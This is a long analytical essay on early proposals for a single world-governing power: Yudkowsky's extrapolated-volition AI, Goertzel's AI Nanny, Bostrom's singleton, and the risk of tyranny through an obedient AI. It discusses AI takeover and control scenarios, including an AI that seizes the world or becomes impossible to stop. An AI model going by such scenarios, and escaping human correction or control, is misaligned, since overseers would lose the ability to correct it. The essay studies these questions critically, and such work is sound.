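Two invented cases show how the AI would handle agreement and conflict. In the first, two hostile towns lie on the same river, and a fever is killing children in both. Many northerners want the southerners to go without medicine because they believe southerners poisoned the water, but mosquitoes actually carry the fever. A northerner who knew this would have no reason for revenge, and one who thought about it longer would see that sick neighbours will keep reinfecting his own children. Some northerners would hate the south anyway but wish they didn't, so the AI gives their hatred less weight. After these corrections, nearly everyone in both towns wants the fever gone, so the AI may act.

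Both towns also claim a hill they hold sacred. Suppose the people of each town would still want the hill for themselves even if they knew the accurate history, thought about it longer and had better character. The AI would then award the hill to nobody, and would not claim that both towns secretly wanted to share it. It might still stop a fanatic from blowing up the hill, since almost everyone in either town would regret that.

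Yudkowsky drew the same contrast with real people. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. He hoped that extrapolation would move most people some way towards Gandhi and King, but accepted that it might not, and that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

An AI that leaves ownership as it is favors the current owners. If the northerners seized the hill last year, they keep it. The southerners could reasonably say that the AI has taken a side, since it could return the hill and prevent anyone from retaking it.

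Another difficulty with weighing wishes by strength is that there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's wish with another's. Yudkowsky said that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, the minority's wish would have to be more than six times as strong to prevail. Whether it met that threshold could depend on the scale the designer chose.

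The rules about restraint were also less firm than they look. In the 2004 text itself, Yudkowsky said that the essay was already obsolete, two days after he had written it. He now thought that requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with something much better. He regarded the rules as features of a pleasant society, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might adopt, and wanted them in the initial design only if they did not slow things down. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The protection against a determined majority, which many readers would find the most reassuring part of the plan, had therefore become optional before the plan was published.

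### What the programmers keep

Two of the stated aims are that the builders should avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind and avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first design. Yudkowsky justified the first aim by calling the builders "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

To show why enemies might accept the same design, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever and cautious enough to build a Friendly AI. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore them. The advice has to be something they would follow in his place. They might therefore tell him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he were wiser, and to include the whole world in the calculation, which is the same advice the American would give them.

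If every project meant to install the same design on behalf of the same people, the race would be less dangerous. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, teams take risks because each minds if a rival wins. Teams with the same plan would have little reason to care which of them won.

But each side in the story accepts the bargain because it expects wiser people to agree with it, so at least one side must be wrong. Yudkowsky saw the problem, and wrote that he would not want the terrorists to find out that everyone would end up an atheist, because they might then be tempted to meddle. The bargain therefore depends partly on nobody knowing the result in advance, and the most capable AI developers would be the most likely to learn it.

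The programmers also keep a good deal of power. They choose what counts as knowing more or thinking better, whose minds go into the extrapolation, and how to combine them. Yudkowsky admitted that these choices would make a huge difference, and that deciding to leave things to humanity is still a decision. Once the extrapolation was running, he would forbid the programmers to adjust it but let them stop it.

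If the first attempt failed, the programmers could try again. The next version might extrapolate from an idealised typical human, one with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he described as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. That figure is the base-2 logarithm of three, so it reflects only the number of options and not how much they differ. A world built on the wishes of all living people might differ enormously from one built on the wishes of imaginary altruists.

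Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a yes, the machine would at some point become impossible for anyone to stop, and the programmers would have no further special role. Yudkowsky thought that the theory of Friendly AI might turn out to require such a judge, but he was uneasy about it because a judge from the present would probably find something horrifying in any future that had made moral progress. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000, for example, might have been appalled by interracial marriage, and possibly by the abolition of slavery.

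A single veto gives the judge much less power than a legislator has. With three tries, however, the judge can use the veto to choose, since rejecting two versions and accepting the third amounts to picking the third. Even a scrupulously honest judge could prefer, each time, the world most like their own.

### A guardian for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build human-level AI, thought all this was far too ambitious. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI that would reliably stay friendly while it redesigned itself. He wanted a more limited machine to keep order while people worked on the problem.

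His AI Nanny would be "somewhat" more intelligent than humans, by which he meant roughly the gap between humans and apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a vast number of robots. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

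Goertzel argued from five premises. Nobody can halt the advance of technology. As it advances, people need less intelligence and less money to do great damage. Humans will become less able to watch for such threats. A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about the Singularity. Finally, a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny must be temporary. He disliked the idea by temperament and compared it to government, which he also found offensive but thought people needed.

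Goertzel's Nanny would hand over power to a more intelligent AI, so nobody would get back the kind of independence that countries have now. The plan also depends on someone solving the problem of friendliness by the deadline, and Goertzel did not explain what should happen if nobody had. The Nanny would then have to keep power past the deadline or hand it to an AI that nobody had reason to trust.

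The limit was not a fixed part of the idea, either. A year later, Goertzel's article for philosophers, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), discussed a Nanny that might either delay the Singularity until people understood it better or prevent it for ever, which would make it a permanent singleton.

The fourth premise has drawn the most direct objection. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of Friendly AI before they could build a safe Nanny. One of the Nanny's rules supports their objection, because to obey it the machine must predict what billions of people would think of a plan if they knew about it. This means extrapolating people's views, though much less far than Yudkowsky proposed.

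Goertzel thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping an AI's goals intact while it rebuilt itself, and the Nanny would do little rebuilding. This is a fair answer about stability, but it doesn't explain how to specify the goals correctly in the first place, which he called a tough problem with no perfect solution. His partial remedy was to make the Nanny open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions, though he conceded that it might misread this instruction too.

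### Method and consent

Yudkowsky had no method for extrapolating anybody's wishes, and wrote that his text stated what he wanted without explaining how to do it. But he argued that a rough answer might be enough. For example, an AI might be unable to predict any one person but be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on some point, which could justify what he called emergency first aid. He expected a bad extrapolation to fail visibly, because the AI would detect that it could not predict people and would stop.

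A bad method can also give a clear answer. Yudkowsky joked about a process that replaces a person, Fred, with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of the leaves. Such a process might find perfect agreement among billions of plants, and the result would not look chaotic enough to set off an alarm. More plausibly, an AI could consistently apply a slightly wrong theory of what it means for people to become wiser. Only somebody like the Last Judge could catch that mistake, and only if the outcome looked wrong to a present-day human. Yudkowsky also did not know how to make the models of people detailed enough to be useful without making them conscious people, and he asked readers to raise the question again in a year.

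Consent is a separate difficulty, because the plan would apply to everyone and nobody would have voted for it. Yudkowsky wanted very strict limits on humans acting on their own guesses about what other people really want. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real wishes over his protests. He exempted the AI because humans extrapolate badly and have an evolved urge to run other people's lives. The exemption depends on how strong the evidence is that the AI lacks both faults. The politician would also claim to lack them, and Fred is in no position to check whether the AI does.

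Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would have no moral authority, and that people who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their minds, though they would have to live with it. He even preferred that it not argue with people or show its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves. A silent ruler may well spare people some humiliation, but it also withholds the reasons for its decisions, which are the main thing people would need in order to object.

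Yudkowsky also discouraged debate beforehand about what the extrapolation would produce. On the SL4 mailing list, he announced that anyone who wanted to argue about it had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $50 for a month. People could still point out problems for free. He said such arguments were fun and distracted everybody from the technical work, without which any AI would probably kill them all. Focusing on the technical work is sensible advice for a programmer, but it is odd to charge people for debating the outcome when their future wishes were supposed to govern the world.

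### Whose wishes count?

The first calculation would include the humans alive when it began. It would exclude animals, though the majority might admit chimpanzees later. It would also exclude people not yet born, except to the extent that the living cared about them. Some living humans are hard cases too. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become a normal adult, so an AI that followed each person's volition might turn babies into something very strange.

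This was one of his reasons for starting with a collective calculation. The other was that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. Once everyone had an unbreakable private domain, no majority could change the arrangement, so any mistake the programmers had made in drawing the boundaries would be permanent.

A design that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes might let a majority treat a minority badly. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would become kind under extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise them. They might also pass a rule that anyone with computing power can do what they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The design could then end up protecting the torturers' property rights, although three years earlier Yudkowsky had wanted a Sysop largely to prevent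 such torture.

Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the plan, worried that it did not rule such things out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He thought a bill of rights from the programmers would amount to taking over the world, but that humanity might well adopt one afterwards. Until then, the Last Judge could refuse.

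His point about error is a good one, but it is weakened by the fact that leaving rights out is not neutral. A programmer who includes a ban on torture imposes one view on everybody, including would-be torturers, while one who leaves it out lets the majority impose its view on the victims, who have no vote because they do not exist yet. It is hard to see why wrongly including the ban would be worse than wrongly leaving it out.

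### Why would the builders let go?

Yudkowsky's argument that nobody need fight over the design applies only to some projects. He set aside those run by people who simply wanted to own the world and those run by people too reckless to suspect that they might be wrong. He said he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. Shulman and Armstrong later expected reckless projects to be in the lead, so the projects Yudkowsky set aside may be the ones that matter most.

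Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell which kind of project they are dealing with. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that if a project found itself in the middle of a sudden takeoff, its members should call the Singularity Institute's specialist in friendliness, who should tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky himself. He thought any other course would add to the danger. The public would therefore learn about a decision that affected everyone only after a handful of people had made it, and would have to take their word about whose wishes the machine was serving.

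In *Superintelligence*, a long response to Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complained of an "elitist strain" that was implicit in Bostrom's thinking and explicit in Yudkowsky's. He objected to the conclusion that a small elite might do best to develop advanced AI in secret. He also thought that both men had shown only that disaster was possible, but wrote as if they had shown it was likely. People have less reason to accept rule by a secretive guardian if ordinary, open research would probably turn out well.

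The charge of elitism is about half right, because Yudkowsky wanted a few people to build the AI but tried hard to deny them any extra influence over the result. Goertzel had made a similar compromise in 2011, when he wrote that a single party might install his AI Nanny "without asking everybody else's permission", though he also described how governments could cooperate to install it.

In 2015 Goertzel suggested, as an alternative, that an AI might absorb human values by living and working with people, without anyone having to write those values down as a goal. This still leaves the problem of whose values count, because the AI would presumably absorb most from the people it spent the most time with, who at first would be its builders and their customers.

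Yudkowsky's answer to the fear of selfish builders was that most people careless enough to choose foolish goals for an AI would also get the engineering wrong, and would kill everyone, themselves included, instead of ruling the world. But a builder could be selfish and still be patient and competent. Any project able to work out the extrapolated wishes of six billion people could also work out those of one person, so its director could use the same research to serve himself. A director who wanted only an obedient AI could skip the extrapolation altogether.

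## How clearly did early writers see the danger of tyranny?

Several years before the talk of extrapolated wishes began, Bostrom had considered what selfish builders might do. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he wrote that a small group of people could form a world government if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the machine arose suddenly and became powerful enough to take over, the future might reflect only the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers. The same paper's appendix also offers a singleton as a remedy for harmful evolution.

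### Where tyranny stood among the risks

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, humanity suddenly goes extinct. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into what he called posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity, but only in an extremely narrow part of the forms that were possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value, for example through evolutionary pressures that a singleton might control.

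Bostrom included tyranny among both the crunches and the shrieks. In one crunch, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, protects itself against revolt with advanced surveillance or mind control, and stops technological progress. Bostrom compared this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. In one shriek, an intolerant world government allows only a very small part of the good that advanced technology could bring.

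Bostrom tried to list the risks in each class from most to least probable. He put the misguided world government second among the crunches, after resource exhaustion and ecological ruin, and the repressive regime third among the shrieks, after takeovers by a self-improving upload and by a badly programmed superintelligence. The upload is arguably a tyrant too, since he imagined a single egoist arranging the whole world to its taste and perhaps preventing anyone else from uploading. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate people's thinking, but he gave the shrieks substantial probability.

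All four classes concern humanity's long-term potential, which has some odd results. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, and could be terminal for the groups it persecuted, but would still be "endurable" for humanity as a whole because it could eventually recover. A mild and popular world government that banned uploads and human enhancement forever would count as an existential catastrophe, though some people would be glad to live under it. Bostrom saw very clearly that a bad regime might never end, but he wrote much less about cruelty, rights and consent, which most people have in mind when they speak of tyranny.

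*The Future of Human Evolution* ends by warning that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Bostrom's own remedy, a singleton, suggests how this could happen. To control evolution, a singleton must have no outside rivals and allow no internal challenge to its constitution, and an oppressive regime would need to meet the same two conditions to become permanent.

Suppose a singleton taxes efficient, joyless minds to support music and friendship, and after a few centuries most inhabitants want to repeal the tax. This might be the drift in values that the singleton exists to resist, or an ordinary change of mind by people with every right to govern themselves. Bostrom thought a singleton could permit novelty and experiment because it could still intervene if some development turned malignant, but he did not explain who would decide which developments were malignant.

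### "All the eggs are in one basket"

In his 2005 note, Bostrom dealt with the danger more directly. States can turn bad too, he wrote, but with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", so if it goes bad, a whole civilisation does.

In a hypothetical world of ten equally populous states, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a vicious government, a tenth of humanity would live under one on average. The average would be the same if everybody belonged to one state with the same 10 per cent chance. But the chance that nobody escapes is 10 per cent with one state and, if the ten states fall independently, only one in ten billion with ten. Real states copy and conquer one another, so the second figure is far too low, but the chance is still smaller with ten states than with one.

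The same kind of arithmetic is an argument against dividing power when a single state can destroy everyone. If each of the ten had a 1 per cent chance of releasing Bostrom's self-copying robots, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.6 per cent. Having many independent powers reduces the risk of universal tyranny but raises that of universal destruction, which explains much of the ambivalence about singletons.

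A divided world also gives a bad state several ways to recover. Competitors may overtake it if it stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology from abroad may gradually reach it, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom wrote that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton.

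In a later essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, law professor Ilya Somin argued that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating. This would matter even if the world government were elected, because a family that is outvoted at home can now sometimes move to another country.

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies and regional diversity within itself. That would restore some of the protections, because people could leave a badly run province for a better one and reformers could point to the better one as an example. But no province could overtake the centre or resist it. A singleton that turned bad could abolish the provinces or make them alike, so these protections would last only as long as the singleton stayed good.

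The economist Bryan Caplan thought that world government was the danger. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković had asked him for a chapter on totalitarianism, he wrote on the blog Econlib (2005), and it appeared in their *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan argued that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and softened only when they died and their successors would not accept further losses of lives and wealth. Those successors lost faith largely because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind until its neighbours could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely, and its elite would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. Robert Wright,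 from whom Bostrom took his historical trend towards a singleton, had compared the sovereignty people would lose to the freedom not to have an inspector look for anthrax in their freezer. Caplan called this best-case thinking. In a passage he later reprinted on Econlib (2008), he put at 5 per cent the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He urged people who wanted countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He admitted that his evidence was thin, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. But he explained why the example of life in other countries, only one item on Bostrom's list, might matter more than the rest.

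By 2008, people in the small field of catastrophic risk were arguing in public about whether they feared government too much or too little. In his talk *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained of a strong libertarian bias among his colleagues. Another speaker had said that morning that the risks of government were quite severe, and Hughes answered that there were risks of anarchy too. He had supported world government since he wrote a college application essay about it in 1978.

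### Watching everyone

Some of Bostrom's most tolerant remarks about central power concern surveillance. In 2002, he listed surveillance with superintelligence, information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. He thought it would make necessary regulations easier to enforce, and he saw a strong initial case for pursuing it "as vigorously as possible". Yet the same paper describes a misguided world government that advanced surveillance protects from revolt.

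He knew about the conflict and conceded in a footnote that dictators could use surveillance. But he added that people can also crush skulls with hammers, and that on balance the technology seemed well worth promoting. He wanted the two-way transparency that the writer David Brin advocated, in which everybody can watch the agencies that watch them.

These positions are consistent. A camera in every laboratory could stop a lone psychopath from making a plague, and it could also help a dictator find every dissident. Someone who thinks the plague much more likely than a permanent dictatorship can reasonably want the camera, and Bostrom did think sudden extinction much more likely than a crunch. His recommendation was therefore conditional, but he put its main condition in a footnote, and that condition is hard to meet. Letting citizens see the police torture a prisoner helps the prisoner only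 if those citizens can vote, sue, strike or call on somebody stronger than the police. A ruler who feared none of these might even broadcast the torture as a deterrent.

A decade later, Bostrom (2013) gave the danger more space in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be an invention that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. Humanity might eventually draw one unless it first found effective ways to coordinate, watch people or restrict dangerous information. In a note, he added that coordination strong enough to continually monitor the whole world's population would create very significant existential risks of its own, at least without adequate safeguards, which he did not describe.

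Bostrom also wrote that people might use speculative talk of catastrophe to justify aggression, costly and potentially oppressive security bureaucracies, or limits on the civil liberties that keep societies "free and sane", which could easily increase existential risk. Caplan similarly warned that exaggerated fear of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government. Bostrom suggested that people who grew more worried about existential risk should worry less about smaller dangers, such as an occasional terrorist attack that kills a few thousand, so that the total amount of fear stayed about the same. This might restrain ordinary security agencies, but it would do little to restrain an agency set up to prevent extinction, which could demand far greater powers.

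Caplan and Bostrom differed over how much surveillance could help a tyrant. Caplan thought it would help to root out dissent but was unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had already been enough to keep a nation in fear. He thought the real threat to such a regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, whom better cameras would not expose. But Bostrom's list of technologies that could help to form a singleton included reliable lie detection, which might expose them. A party that could test every candidate for sincere belief would avoid the problem that Caplan thought had brought down the Soviet Union.

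### One singleton to prevent another

The 2005 note also presents a singleton as protection against tyranny. Bostrom listed avoiding extreme inequality among its advantages. Without a singleton, he argued, a state, an elite group or one individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He acknowledged that the winner might then form a singleton, but thought that one created earlier could have shared the benefits more fairly.

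Creating a singleton to prevent a tyrannical one makes sense if the singleton hypothesis is true and one will form anyway. People would then do better to choose its rules early, while nobody knows who would otherwise win, than to accept whatever rules the winner imposes. If no singleton would have formed, however, creating one adds an avoidable danger.

It also depends on keeping the early singleton out of the wrong hands. A group that wants to rule two hundred independent countries has to defeat or frighten all of them, but if those countries have already set up one agency that can overpower any of them, the group only has to capture that agency. Hitler, for example, took over Germany's existing police force and civil service and didn't have to create them.

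Waiting to form a singleton could also be dangerous. In 2013, Bostrom suggested that humanity's last and best chance to form one might come when technology matures. If humanity were still divided then, it might split into competing factions that nobody could reunite, and war, economic competition or a race to colonise space could gradually ruin its prospects. On this view, both forming a singleton and failing to form one may be irreversible, which is a reason to want a good design early but doesn't justify accepting a poor one.

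### Two bad futures in *Superintelligence*

Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about a single AI that takes over the world with goals nobody would have chosen. In chapter 11, he asks what would happen if several superintelligent systems competed and none could rule.

Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell sharply once engines could do their work for less. Machines would be cheaper and better than people in almost every job, though some human labour might keep its value because customers preferred it, as people now pay more for some handmade goods. People with enough capital could still live very well, while those with only their labour to sell might be unable to support themselves. Digital workers could fare worse. Their owners might copy them until wages barely covered the cost of running them, and might replace each tired worker with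 a copy made when it was rested. If the workers were conscious, this could mean an enormous number of short lives that ended whenever it suited the employer. He also repeated his older concern that competition might leave no conscious minds at all.

A multipolar world might not stay multipolar. One power could pull ahead by developing a later technology first. Large groups of copies with the same goals could work together without the quarrels that limit human organisations, and so outgrow everyone else. Or the competing powers might unite by treaty. People who had chosen a multipolar world because they feared tyranny could end up with a singleton anyway.

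These are good reasons not to consider a balance of power safe, but they don't show that a singleton would be safer. The misery described in the chapter comes mostly from unregulated competition, so a fair comparison would be with an unrestrained singleton. Comparing ordinary markets with a well-governed world state assumes the answer, and so does comparing a peaceful federation of states with Stalin's rule.

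In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended that the projects or states developing superintelligence work together, so that they could spend more on safety, avoid violent conflict and share ideas about how to control the machine. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, also summarises his "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by promising in advance that profits above some astronomically high level would go to everyone.

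The principle concerns who should benefit, not who should decide. A ruler could give everyone on Earth a fortune, sincerely serve ideals that most of them share, and still allow nobody to vote or complain. Such a world would be far better than the repressive regime of 2002, but its people would depend entirely on the ruler staying generous.

Bostrom thought that an international project might need almost unachievable security, including nearly complete isolation from the rest of the world. Such security makes sense if one leaked file could start a second, careless project. But the more isolated a team is, the harder it is for the people it is supposed to serve to check whether it is doing so. A few inspectors inside the project could report to governments outside, though each inspector might also leak the file.

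He wanted cooperation to begin early, before anyone knew who would gain most from it, but saw that early cooperation is hard to arrange because few people think the matter important. At that stage, governments and companies might accept only a broad statement such as the common good principle. Broad statements are easy to sign partly because they leave the hardest decisions for later, when the signatories know which of them is ahead.

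The Baruch Plan of 1946, which Bostrom cited as a possible route to a singleton, failed over whether the great powers should keep their vetoes on nuclear matters. The veto would have let a powerful offender block its own punishment, but it was also a minority's only protection from the majority. A workable plan would have needed a compromise, perhaps a narrow list of offences and a court that both sides trusted, though it is hard to imagine such a court in 1946.

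### A constitution nobody wrote

Bostrom did not work out a constitution for any of the singletons he listed. Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating humanity's wishes went further than anyone else's in describing what a ruler's goals should be, but it gave people no reliable way to dismiss the ruler if those goals were wrong.

This is a large gap, because the usual limits on power may not work in a singleton. A singleton can have a legislature, a court and an executive, as a country does, and still count as one agency from the outside. But a court's ruling against a national government has force partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on the judges, officials may resign and the public may strike. If machines do the policing and most of the work, a court needs another way to make the executive obey, one that the executive can't switch off.

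In 2013, Bostrom argued that people are probably confused about what is ultimately valuable and should therefore preserve their ability to recognise value and change course. In his example, a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal and turned out to be dismally flawed. Bostrom used this to argue for preventing existential catastrophes, but the principle could also have guided the design of a world constitution, since one that nobody can amend would lock in its designers' choices even if they proved mistaken. However, he had earlier required a singleton to prevent every internal challenge to its constitution. To satisfy both requirements, designers would need to distinguish a legitimate amendment from a coup and ensure that the singleton could do so too.

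Succession received even less attention, though Goertzel did set a time limit for his AI Nanny. Caplan thought totalitarian governments had been weakest at succession, and he feared any technology that might reduce that weakness. A superintelligent machine or an upload need not age or die, so it could rule without needing a successor.

Some later writers have doubted whether any human regime could be permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor asked for a plausible account of a global oppressive system lasting more than a hundred generations, and argued that genetic chance and badly chosen spouses almost always upset such plans within a few generations. Another replied that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile. The first contributor's doubt is reasonable for dynasties,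 but it doesn't apply to a ruler that needs no heirs, such as an AI.

The early texts describe a good singleton mostly by its competence and aims. Even Bostrom's "wise" singleton, as *Superintelligence 8* defines it, could be a patient, well-informed tyrant. Much later, *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposed considerations that should carry extra weight in long-term AI policy, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. These considerations describe directions in which policy should move from a variety of moral starting points. They can help someone choose between two proposals, but they don't specify who could remove a ruler or how.

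The other thing missing is any estimate of how likely a singleton was to be good. Bostrom's rule of thumb for moral action, which he called "maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes it fairly easy to see which numbers one would need. Let *q* be the chance of an existential catastrophe if nobody deliberately sets up a singleton, including the chance that some group seizes the world. Let *b* be the chance that a singleton set up on purpose becomes a permanent tyranny, and *r* the chance of some other existential catastrophe if it does not. Setting one up reduces the total risk only if

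*b* + (1 − *b*)*r* < *q*, which means *b* < (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

With invented figures of 25 per cent for *q* and 5 per cent for *r*, the singleton is worth having if the chance of tyranny is below about 21 per cent. If *q* is only 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. If the attempt to create a singleton also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic war, the limit in the first case would fall from 21 to about 12 per cent. The calculation treats extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad, as maxipok does, so the limits should be lower for anyone who thinks that endless torture would be worse than extinction.

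Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he didn't divide that figure among disasters or between worlds with and without a singleton. Somin came closer to estimating *b* when he wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that even if a world government were established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent. A figure in that range could be above or below any of the limits given earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, but this is the overall chance, which is low partly because a world government may never form.

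Caplan's 5 per cent also combines the chance that a world government forms with the chance that it becomes and stays totalitarian. If he had put the chance of a world government forming in the next thousand years at 50 per cent, his figure would imply a 10 per cent chance that such a government would become totalitarian and stay so for a thousand years, well below the limit of 21 per cent. If he had put it at 10 per cent, the implied chance would be 50 per cent, more than twice the limit.

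## How did tolerance of central control become a liability?

The early plans for a single power often put no human in charge of it. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would have granted its programmers no request that it would deny a stranger, and his 2004 design would have followed the wishes of humanity as a whole. A person could support such a machine and still oppose every human dictator. That position became much harder to hold once people expected the machine to take orders. Later, the founders of a leading laboratory treated the prospect of a single winner as a reason to build AI themselves. Bostrom published an argument about policing the whole world, and critics began to interpret safety policy as a plan for world rule.

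### When the machine takes orders

Yudkowsky never had a method for working out what humanity would want if it were wiser. Obedience is a more modest aim and easier to test. An engineer can give an AI an order and see whether it complies, but nobody can check an AI's answer against what a wiser humanity would want. Customers also pay for machines that do what they ask. An obedient AI reliably does what its controller intends, whoever that is.

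Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, quote the stated aim of Britain's Alignment Project, which pays for technical safety research. It wants to ensure that "AI systems operate according to our goals". Whose goals these are hardly matters for an office assistant. It would matter enormously for a machine that nobody else could resist, as the following argument shows:

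1. One project gains a lead that no rival can overcome.
2. Its AI reliably does whatever its controller intends.
3. Nobody can resist the AI, so nobody can resist the controller.
4. The controller can therefore put down any threat and control the major features of the world. Together, controller and machine are a singleton.
5. The machine's obedience puts no limit on what the controller may want.

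If all five steps hold, engineers could solve the technical problem perfectly and the world could still end up under a tyrant. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that the future might reflect only the values of a superintelligence's owners, but this was then one item on a long list of disasters. Once obedience became the aim, the same outcome could also result from achieving it.

Invented figures show how the balance of dangers changes. Let *p* be the chance that the winning project's AI obeys, *m* the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and *a* the chance that a controller with an obedient AI becomes a permanent tyrant. The total risk is

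(1 − *p*)*m* + *pa*.

With *m* at 90 per cent and *a* at 20 per cent, raising *p* from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the total risk from 55 to 27 per cent, so the technical work is well worth doing. But the controller's share of that risk rises from less than a fifth to two thirds. Even perfect obedience leaves a risk of 20 per cent.

More reliable obedience could also raise *a*. A would-be tyrant has reason to hesitate before giving an army to a machine that might turn on him, but reliable obedience removes that reason. Most people also behave fairly decently partly because others can refuse to work for them, trade with them or vote for them. A ruler whose machines did all the work and fighting could ignore such refusals, and the position would attract people who wanted it for bad reasons. But a ruler who already had everything might gain little by hurting anyone. History is a poor guide to the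 size of *a*, because every past dictator needed soldiers and tax collectors.

The argument is weakest at its first two steps. If several projects finish close together, none of their controllers rules the others, though this protection depends on the balance of power between them. A developer might also train the AI to refuse certain orders, such as an order to fire on a parliament. This shifts some power from the controller to whoever writes the list of refusals, but they may be the same person, and that person may be able to delete the list. It would probably be safer to have the AI act on important orders only after several independent people had approved them, because abuse would then require a conspiracy. Such a committee could still be a singleton, just as a democratic world republic could.

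A machine that no human controls avoids the danger of a bad controller, but if its goals are slightly wrong, perhaps nobody can correct it. People who prefer an obedient machine accept a risk of abuse to avoid a mistake that nobody could undo. That seems reasonable while nobody knows how to specify good goals. But when asked who will rule, they can no longer say that no human will.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

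If whoever controls the first very powerful AI may rule the world, everyone who distrusts the current leader in AI has a reason to overtake it. Emails between the founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, show one example of this reasoning. The emails became public largely through a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of the founders.

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In the same email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he therefore suggested that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Google's parent company owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded. In a 2016 email, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and wrote that it would be really bad news if the laboratory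 won, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

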